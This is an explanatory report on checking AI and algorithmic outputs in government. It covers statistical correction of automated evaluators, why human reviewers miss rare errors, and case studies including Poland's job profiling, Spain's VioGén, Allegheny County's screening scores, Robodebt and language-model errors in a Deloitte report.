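Out of 10,000 outputs, about 390 would then be bad. The evaluator flags 312 of them and misses 78. It also flags 3% of the 9,610 sound outputs, or 288, for a total of 600 flags. Nearly half the flags are false alarms because sound outputs are so much more common than bad ones. The correction improves the agency's estimate but does not identify the 78 people whose bad outputs the evaluator missed.

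*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an evaluator to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same criticism, and found that the correction matters most for rare errors. The evaluator had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Its raw counts overstate the true rate when that rate is below about 13% and understate it when it is above. Where the evaluator found a match in about 20% of pairs, the correction changed the result by less than one percentage point. By the same formula, a raw rate of 5% would fall to about 2%.

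### How well the correction holds

The formula is exact if the agency knows the sensitivity and specificity, but it has to estimate them from human labels. Suppose the specificity of 0.97 came from 200 sound outputs, of which the evaluator wrongly flagged six. The 95% interval for specificity would run from about 0.936 to 0.989. Even if the sensitivity is exactly right, putting those two values into the formula gives estimates of the true error rate from just below zero to about 6%, so the estimate of 3.9% is much less precise than it looks.

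*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For films, it estimated the evaluator's specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The labellers could also see the evaluator's verdict on their form, so anchoring may have made the evaluator look more accurate than it was.

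Even with plenty of labels, a correction can be wrong if the labels come from unrepresentative cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), on harmful online content, warns that an evaluator may do worse on risky or widely seen material than on a convenient validation set. Similarly, if a benefits agency validated its evaluator on short, clear interviews, the evaluator might do worse on long ones that used an interpreter.

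Zhang and colleagues point out that, in their coffee-ordering system, the formula also cannot recover a rate from an evaluator that never flags anything. Its result is then zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the common shortcut of measuring an evaluator's mistakes on one system and using the same figures to correct its scores for another. Two language models answered biology exam questions, and the better one actually led by 4.8 percentage points. The evaluator's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the shared figures put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead. The shared figures came from the weaker model and did not fit the better one, whose answers the evaluator was much worse at judging.

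The formula made this worse because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the example above, that divisor is 0.77, which magnifies mistakes only slightly. For the weaker model in Fiedler's test it was about 0.38, so the correction multiplied the mistaken gap of 12.7 points by about 2.6. Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each model did not solve the problem, because the divisor for the better model was only about 0.09. This magnifies mistakes roughly elevenfold, and the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting the divisor with a confidence interval and making weaker claims when it is low. An agency that replaces its summarising tool should therefore label some of the new tool's outputs before it trusts a corrected comparison with the old one.

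Fiedler got better results from prediction-powered inference, which starts with the human labels and uses the evaluator to adjust them. Suppose people label a random 500 of 10,000 outputs and find errors in 4%. The evaluator flags 6.5% of those 500 but only 6% of all 10,000, which suggests that the sample had a slightly higher share of bad outputs than the full set. If the agency gave the evaluator full weight, it would lower its estimate by half a point, to 3.5%. The method gives a poor evaluator less weight, so the estimate stays close to the human labels. In the biology test, the method identified the better model but estimated that model's lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

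Scores from an evaluator that agrees closely with people still need correction. In Arawjo's simulations of numerical scores, the risk of finding a false difference between two systems was often highest when the evaluator agreed almost perfectly with people. This is probably because a very consistent evaluator produces so little random noise that even a small bias looks like a real difference. Arawjo's software applies prediction-powered corrections and gives no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. An agency would need far more labels for rare errors. If 4% of outputs were bad, a random sample of 15 would contain no bad outputs more than half the time.

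## How well reviewers catch errors in experiments

An agency can test its human reviewers the way it would test an automated evaluator. A reviewer's hit rate, or sensitivity, is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, or 1 minus the specificity, is the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 2% of them are wrong. The reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject 5% of the rest:

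| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sound outputs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

The reviewers stop 140 errors and miss 60. They also reject 490 sound outputs, or seven for every two errors they stop.

How much this helps depends on how accurately staff replace the 630 rejected outputs. If every replacement is correct, only the 60 missed errors remain. If one replacement in ten is wrong, that adds 63 errors, for a total of 123. Because 22% of the rejected outputs were wrong to begin with, the agency would end up with more errors than it would have had without any review if staff got more than 22% of the replacements wrong.

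The more accurate the system, the harder it is for reviewers to improve on it. If only 0.2% of 10,000 outputs were wrong, the same reviewers would catch 14 errors, miss six and reject 499 correct outputs. If one in ten of the replacements for rejected outputs were wrong, review would raise the number of errors from 20 to about 57.

Reviewers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they reject an output, but they will then miss more errors. Psychologists call the amount of evidence a reviewer requires the criterion, and distinguish it from the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from sound ones. In their standard model, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs could cut false alarms to 1% by requiring stronger evidence, but would then catch only about 44% of errors.

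### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists have studied this mainly with images, partly because airport screeners look for weapons that almost no bag contains. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

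Eye-tracking helps to explain why people miss rare targets. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, and they decide sooner that there is nothing to find. They also become less willing to call a suspicious object a target, so they miss a larger share of the targets but raise fewer false alarms.

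*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "absent", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

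Telling people after every search whether they were right made the shift larger. Most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. Officials who approve AI outputs rarely learn straight away whether they were right, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate how many errors these officials miss.

These experiments most often tested error rates in a range that includes 2%, but they used pictures and arrays of shapes or letters. Reading a benefits letter is a different task, and a reviewer who has to find a source for every statement cannot stop early as easily as someone looking at an X-ray.

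Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues explain that when people sort items that differ by degree and get no feedback, they may widen a category as examples of it become scarce. Reviewers of a much-improved summarising tool might therefore start to count clumsy sentences as errors, and the recorded error rate would stay the same even though the summaries had got better.

### The case against relying on oversight

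*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the most developed criticism of human review in government. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies call for.

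An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Even reviewers with real discretion are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Automation bias can lead them to follow a bad recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to do nothing because the system raised no alert. When they overrule an algorithm, they often reject a good prediction.

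Green also cites evidence against relying on the usual criteria for "meaningful" input. Most officials in high-stakes work can already disagree with the system, but they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is incorrect. People also give extra weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, often without noticing. In experiments, risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to put more weight on risk than on other considerations.

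Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge whether its predictions are good, which can be harder than making a prediction.

Green adds that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people criticised it, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency can thus take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame its errors on officials who did not choose or design it.

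*State v. Loomis* shows a further contradiction. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing if they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. An agency that doesn't trust a system to run without a reviewer should fix it or stop using it.

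The argument is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because nobody can check them when the decision is made. An official can at least check a summary against a transcript. Unreliable reviewers can still be useful. Those in the example above miss 30% of errors but stop 140. The claim about legitimacy is plausible, but it rests on examples. A survey of policies cannot show how many agencies would have rejected a system if they could not have promised human review. Green also accepts that better design may improve oversight, but says how much is an open empirical question.

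### Which advice people follow

Automation bias implies that people defer to machines in general. Several experiments suggest instead that people choose which advice to accept.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, showed people a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert, so the experiment found no automation bias in this sense. It could not rule out that people gave too much weight to both kinds of prediction.

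In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find it when they repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. A scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits shortly before that test may have made the civil servants more alert to bias.

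In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to send police. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. This could help them reject a faulty recommendation, but it may also stop a fair system from correcting an officer's prejudice.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people would correct a system that discriminates. The team, based mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one from each pair.

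About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

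Participants often went against the AI's advice, though their choices still reflected some of its bias. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers paid them according to how their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice.

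The payments may have affected this result because they rewarded performance and not fairness, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two, at 92% compared with 85% in the banking task. Public officials have different incentives, but their targets may also conflict with fairness. In follow-up interviews, professionals saw their role as representing their employer and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

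### When people and AI work together

Whether to have a reviewer depends partly on what would happen without one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as a case reviewer does.

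On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One team of researchers found both patterns using the same design and AI systems with the same accuracy:

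| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, the AI gave 73 correct answers and the people using it gave 69. They may have corrected some of the AI's mistakes, but they introduced four more than they corrected. In the bird task, people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

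This supports part of Green's argument, because agencies often choose AI for tasks that it does better than their staff. But the averages cover many kinds of task and count dangerous mistakes no more heavily than trivial ones. A reviewer who gets several trivial answers wrong by changing them, but stops one wrongful refusal of benefits, may lower the accuracy score and still be worth having. The law may also require a human reviewer.

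The 2024 analysis covered studies published up to June 2023, so most of the systems were not generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers published by October 2026. People again did better with AI than alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from those experiments.

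AI agents selected the papers and extracted the results for this update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so some figures may be wrong. Still, the update reaches the same conclusion as the earlier analysis, although the two share almost no studies.

### Checking a language model's work

Most experiments on generative AI measure the quality of the finished work, not the share of the AI's mistakes that people catch. The work can be good on average even when people catch only a small share, because the AI may have made few mistakes. In their labelling experiment, Schroeder and colleagues also did not count how many wrong suggestions people rejected.

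In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how people check an AI model's marking. In four workshops, specialists in psychology and computer science checked marks that an OpenAI model had given to students' answers. They had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Many participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. That may be a better use of a short session, but it leaves the other answers unchecked, including any that the AI marked wrongly in an unexpected way. The participants also wanted a clear idea of their responsibilities and more insight into how the AI reached its marks. Faas and colleagues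 were studying how people experienced the work, and reported no comparison of how many errors each approach caught.

### Planting known errors

Airports in many countries test their screeners with planted threats, using software to insert an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot the image learn at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

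In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real searches contained a T. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 extra searches that all contained a T among the real ones, and showed students where the T was after they had answered. In another version, the extra searches came in a single batch and half contained a T.

Both versions helped students find more of the real targets without increasing false alarms, which stayed below 2.2%. The students took about 8% longer to decide that there was no T. They also had to do 50 extra searches, which added a fifth to their workload.

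Later experiments showed that planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When students looked for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. An agency that planted only wrong dates might therefore do little to help reviewers notice missing facts. The benefit of planting targets seemed to come from making them appear more common, not from the feedback.

An agency might have to plant many errors to make errors seem common. In the first experiment, the scattered searches raised the share of searches containing a target from 10% to 25%. An agency with a 2% error rate would have to add about 31 planted errors to every 100 real outputs to reach 25%, or about nine to reach 10%. It would also have to keep all the planted errors from reaching the public.

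*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for people's tendency to miss rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test images did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

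Even if planting errors does not make reviewers better, it is a way to measure how good they are. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, their hit rate is about 70%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 82%. If they also stopped 140 real errors, the total number of real errors was probably between about 170 and 250. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

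### Changing the question or the incentives

An agency can ask reviewers to decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions made with an algorithm. Deciding first also reduces the anchoring that affects labelling. But the reviewer then has to do the original task as well as the check.

Another approach is to change what reviewers look for. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the object that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. They no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones, but they picked an object in every search, even when there was no target. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the object they had picked was a target, people again missed rare targets more often. Similarly, a reviewer asked to name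 the most doubtful sentence in every summary could end up flagging sentences in summaries that have no errors.

Rewards can help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned a larger reward than others, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Misleading people about their performance can also work. In a breast-screening task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report one. An agency that did this would be deceiving its staff and would probably get more false alarms.

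### Explanations, training and time

Evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations also had no effect on trust among the Dutch police officers. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment could see how much each characteristic, including gender, had affected the AI's grade, but the generic AI still influenced them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites further studies in which explanations did not reliably stop people accepting wrong advice.

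The 2026 update is more favourable. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments that included explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the explanations may not be the cause, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Gains were also larger when people and AI did separate parts of a task. An agency might therefore have software compare every date and payment with the case file, while an official judges whether the letter answers the claimant's question.

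Green writes that training can reduce automation bias but does not remove it, and cites studies in which the bias persisted even after researchers told people to verify the system's answers. Subject knowledge may help, since the bird experiment suggests that people who are good at a task make better use of AI.

Experiments offer only indirect support for giving reviewers more time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on a system, and that making people accountable for their decisions reduces it. In visual search, however, Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without time limits, and Becker and colleagues report that forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the problem of rare targets. Findings are mixed on whether adding a second searcher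 helps, and doing so can double the staff time.

Those limits and delays applied to single searches, most of which lasted seconds. They provide little evidence about an official who has 20 minutes for a case instead of 10, and who might use the extra time to open the file or telephone the claimant. An agency could test whether extra time helps reviewers catch errors by giving some reviewers a smaller caseload for a month and planting the same errors in everyone's work.

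## What happened when agencies relied on human review

Evidence from working agencies should be a better guide than experiments, in which nobody loses a benefit because of a mistake and participants know less about their cases than officials do. But the evidence from agencies is often limited. The most common figure is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject.

### Override rates in Poland, Spain and Catalonia

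In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. Job centre counsellors completed a 24-item questionnaire from existing records and an interview. The software scored the answers and suggested a profile, which the counsellor could change. People in the third profile, around 30% of the unemployed, had almost no access to the usual training and job schemes.

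Counsellors seldom changed the suggestion. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports an early override rate of just under 1%, and a later count was below 4%. Counsellors had to justify changing a suggestion but not accepting it. According to AlgorithmWatch, they mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

Job centre staff accepted the profiling results, but not because they trusted them. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it.

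An earlier article by the same researchers, *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), describes how counsellors influenced which profile a person received. The questionnaire listed 22 answers about obstacles to finding work, but homelessness was not among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The 4% override rate does not count answers that staff adjusted before the software calculated a score, so it understates counsellors' influence, which they did not always use to get people more help.

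The low rate was not evidence that the profiles were right either. The ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. The ministry had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work, so there was no correct answer to compare a profile with. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, saying that parliament should have specified the data it used. The government withdrew the scheme in 2019.

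Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. An officer enters her answers to questions, and the software rates her risk from none to extreme. Officers protect her according to that rating, with measures ranging from occasional checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

Officers in Spain are widely reported to keep the VioGén algorithm's score in 95% of cases, but the figure is old. *Auditoría Externa del sistema VioGén* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, takes it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also cites a 2014 study. Officials gave The New York Times about the same figure for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but this could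 be a new count or the old one repeated.

Officers kept 95% of Viogén's risk scores, and Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from this that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". That may be true, but careful officers would also keep most of the scores if the system were accurate.

The New York Times reports that about 8% of women scored as negligible risk and 14% of those scored as low risk later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women killed had negligible or low scores. The system and the officers together missed some of the gravest dangers, but we can't tell from these deaths how many of the scores a more careful officer would have raised.

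An override can also make things worse. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband and asked for protection. The VioGén software rated her risk as low, and the officers, without making further inquiries, recorded it as "not appreciated", an even lower rating. In 2020 Spain's National Court ruled against the interior ministry because the Civil Guard had not protected her adequately. A count of overrides would include this case as an example of people using their own judgement. The government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

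Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that professionals, who make the final decision, seem to agree with the tool in the great majority of cases, but it gives no percentage. The researcher Carlos Castillo reports that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, staff who judge cases independently should raise its risk estimates more often than they lower them. Separate counts of increases and decreases would therefore be more informative than the total number of changes.

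RisCanvi's accuracy is hard to establish because staff decide who gets temporary release, and nobody can observe whether the other prisoners would have reoffended on it. Eticas cites a study in which 42.7% of prisoners with a medium or high risk score for violence did not reoffend on temporary release, but cautions that a much larger sample is needed. The Catalan justice department told Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* that an external audit in 2023 had found the tool's predictive capacity "robust", while the study covered in the article found mismatches in some predictions. *El Estado algorítmico* uses VioGén and RisCanvi to argue that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice, but high rates of agreement between officials and the tools are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

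### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations and change 400 of them:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 3,000 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff correct | 380 | 200 |
| Sound recommendations that staff spoil | 20 | 200 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 140 | 3,000 |

Office A's staff correct most of the errors. Office B's staff introduce as many errors as they correct, so its clients would have done equally well without the review.

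A high override rate can be just as misleading. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often reject a risk assessment's advice to release a defendant before trial, which has inflated detention rates. Judges have also been harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

To tell the two offices apart, someone has to label a random sample of all cases without seeing the AI's output or the official's decision. Records of which documents an official opened, and for how long, would help identify officials who approve without reading. In Poland, the agency would also have needed to compare the answers on the form with what people had said in their interviews.

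The most direct test of human review is whether staff reject wrong outputs more often than correct ones. An agency can plant errors to run this test, but software faults sometimes introduce them by accident.

### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

Such a fault produced the best evidence in favour of human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from public records about the family. If the model put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag. A screener could then decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

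For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw the wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares recalculated scores with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made. It covers 11,802 reports, excluding calls on which screeners had no choice.

Screeners investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory flag, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. They did better when the software understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to do so, because more than half of the understated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest.

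The screeners used the software's scores but did not follow them blindly. Before the software was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved a mandatory flag. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

Several things made this easier for them than for Poland's counsellors. They had the details of the call and could open the underlying records, which still showed the family's true history. Many of the errors were also mild. And they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed; De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who started later would do as well.

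In this study, a score was a "mistake" if it differed from the one the model would have produced with the right inputs. Even with the right inputs, the model could have been wrong about the child. Some families flagged by mistake may have needed an investigation anyway, so the 57% is not a count of screeners' errors. But except at the highest scores, screeners showed little sign of correcting overstated risk, which matters to parents who face an unnecessary investigation.

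The screeners also seem to have protected families without discovering that the software was broken, so their good decisions did not alert the county to a fault that affected many cases. The screen did not show the model's inputs, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have spotted the fault if it had. To find it, someone had to compare the live inputs with the records.

### Michigan's fraud findings

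Staff in other agencies had far less to work with. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants and employers had reported. A mismatch could lead to a suspicion of fraud. The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer by the deadline, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

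In 2017 the agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

The comparison suggests that people helped, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. Staff may have handled cases with better evidence, where a fraud finding was more likely to be right whoever made it. "Some part" also covers anything from a full investigation to a brief look at the screen.

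Even with staff involved, more than four findings in ten were wrong. An official who saw only the mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire had little evidence of innocence. The claimant might have explained that the employer had recorded a final payment in the wrong week, but someone had to reach them first. Staff could not correct findings made by the computer alone until people appealed, and many people first heard of the accusation when the state took their money.

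### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by risk, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials received no information about why a score was high.

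An official in that position could open the file and demand more documents, but could not test the reason for the suspicion. If the reason was the applicant's nationality, the official could not have learned that from the childcare receipts. Dutch officials knew that the software had flagged someone but not why, so they had a reason to distrust the applicant but no specific concern to check. DWP mixes random requests into its checks on Universal Credit advances, so a referral there is weaker evidence against the applicant.

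Officials also had little power to reduce a debt they thought absurdly large for the parent's mistake. Until 2019 the Dutch tax administration interpreted the law to mean that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

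The model was only one cause, as fraud investigators also treated every client of certain childcare agencies as a suspect, whatever their individual score. Reviewing the model's outputs more carefully would not have helped those parents, because the people running the investigations shared the assumptions built into the model.

### Robodebt

Australia removed a human check that had worked reasonably well. Its welfare agency had long compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, staff could ask employers for payslips and work out whether someone had been overpaid. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, the agency largely stopped these staff checks. It asked recipients to explain the difference, and if they could not, the software divided their annual income evenly across the year.

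Suppose a woman was unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly reported no income, then found a job and earned A$2,000 in each of the other 13. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The averaging made it look as though she had concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, so the agency would demand money back.

A single payslip could have exposed the mistake, but the agency had shifted the job of finding it to people who might have left the employer years before. Officials reviewing the debt notices would have needed fresh evidence, or the authority to refuse to use averages. Having them check the arithmetic and sign every notice would not have solved the problem, because the division was correct.

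Staff objected to Robodebt, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who warned the department's leaders in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts. It continued until legal challenges ended it. The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "crude and cruel".

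### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Sampled checks can fail too, even with qualified staff and plenty of time. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time lawyers reviewed a random sample of about 5% of its judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the decision before the board issued it. No AI was involved, but the process closely resembles having experts check a random sample of an AI system's drafts.

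Cases were selected for review at random, so Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader, David Ames and David Marcus could fairly compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions across nearly 600,000 cases in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019). Veterans appealed against reviewed decisions about as often as unreviewed ones, and the higher court overturned both at about the same rate. The sample was large enough to rule out a sizeable benefit from review.

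Ho and colleagues trace the failure to the programme's two purposes. The lawyers were supposed to correct errors, but the board also used their findings to report its accuracy, which it put at well over 90%. Every error they recorded lowered that figure. They applied a forgiving standard, so they let through many decisions that the court would later reject. States that reviewed their own food aid payments had a similar incentive to record few errors, though the board, unlike the states, could not earn a federal bonus.

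The result shows that a random sample measures only the errors its reviewers are willing to record, not that random samples are useless. The board could have noticed the problem by comparing its accuracy figure with what happened in court.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Cases involving language models are more recent, and few have had a full inquiry. One of the clearest concerns a report that people had supposedly checked. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to Australia's employment department about software that penalises welfare recipients. A university researcher had found that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court ruling on Robodebt. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model, and maintained that its findings were sound.

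In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police, in England, told MPs that a false statement in one of the force's intelligence reports came from Microsoft's Copilot. The report described trouble at a match between West Ham and the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv that never took place. Local officials had relied on the force's intelligence when they barred Maccabi's supporters from a game in Birmingham.

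In both cases, people could see the false statement, change it and refuse to use it. Looking up a football fixture takes a minute, but checking was not clearly anyone's job, and several people handled the documents before an outsider noticed the error.

Managers sometimes do not know that there is an AI output to review. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who make policy on AI in British public services or work with it there, with a focus on support for children with special educational needs. Participants described council staff "secretly" using ChatGPT and pasting in internal case notes. An employee who does this may read every answer closely, but the council cannot sample answers it has no record of, or find the families affected if the model makes a particular mistake. The interviews show that the practice exists but do not measure how common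 it is.

### The cost of checking

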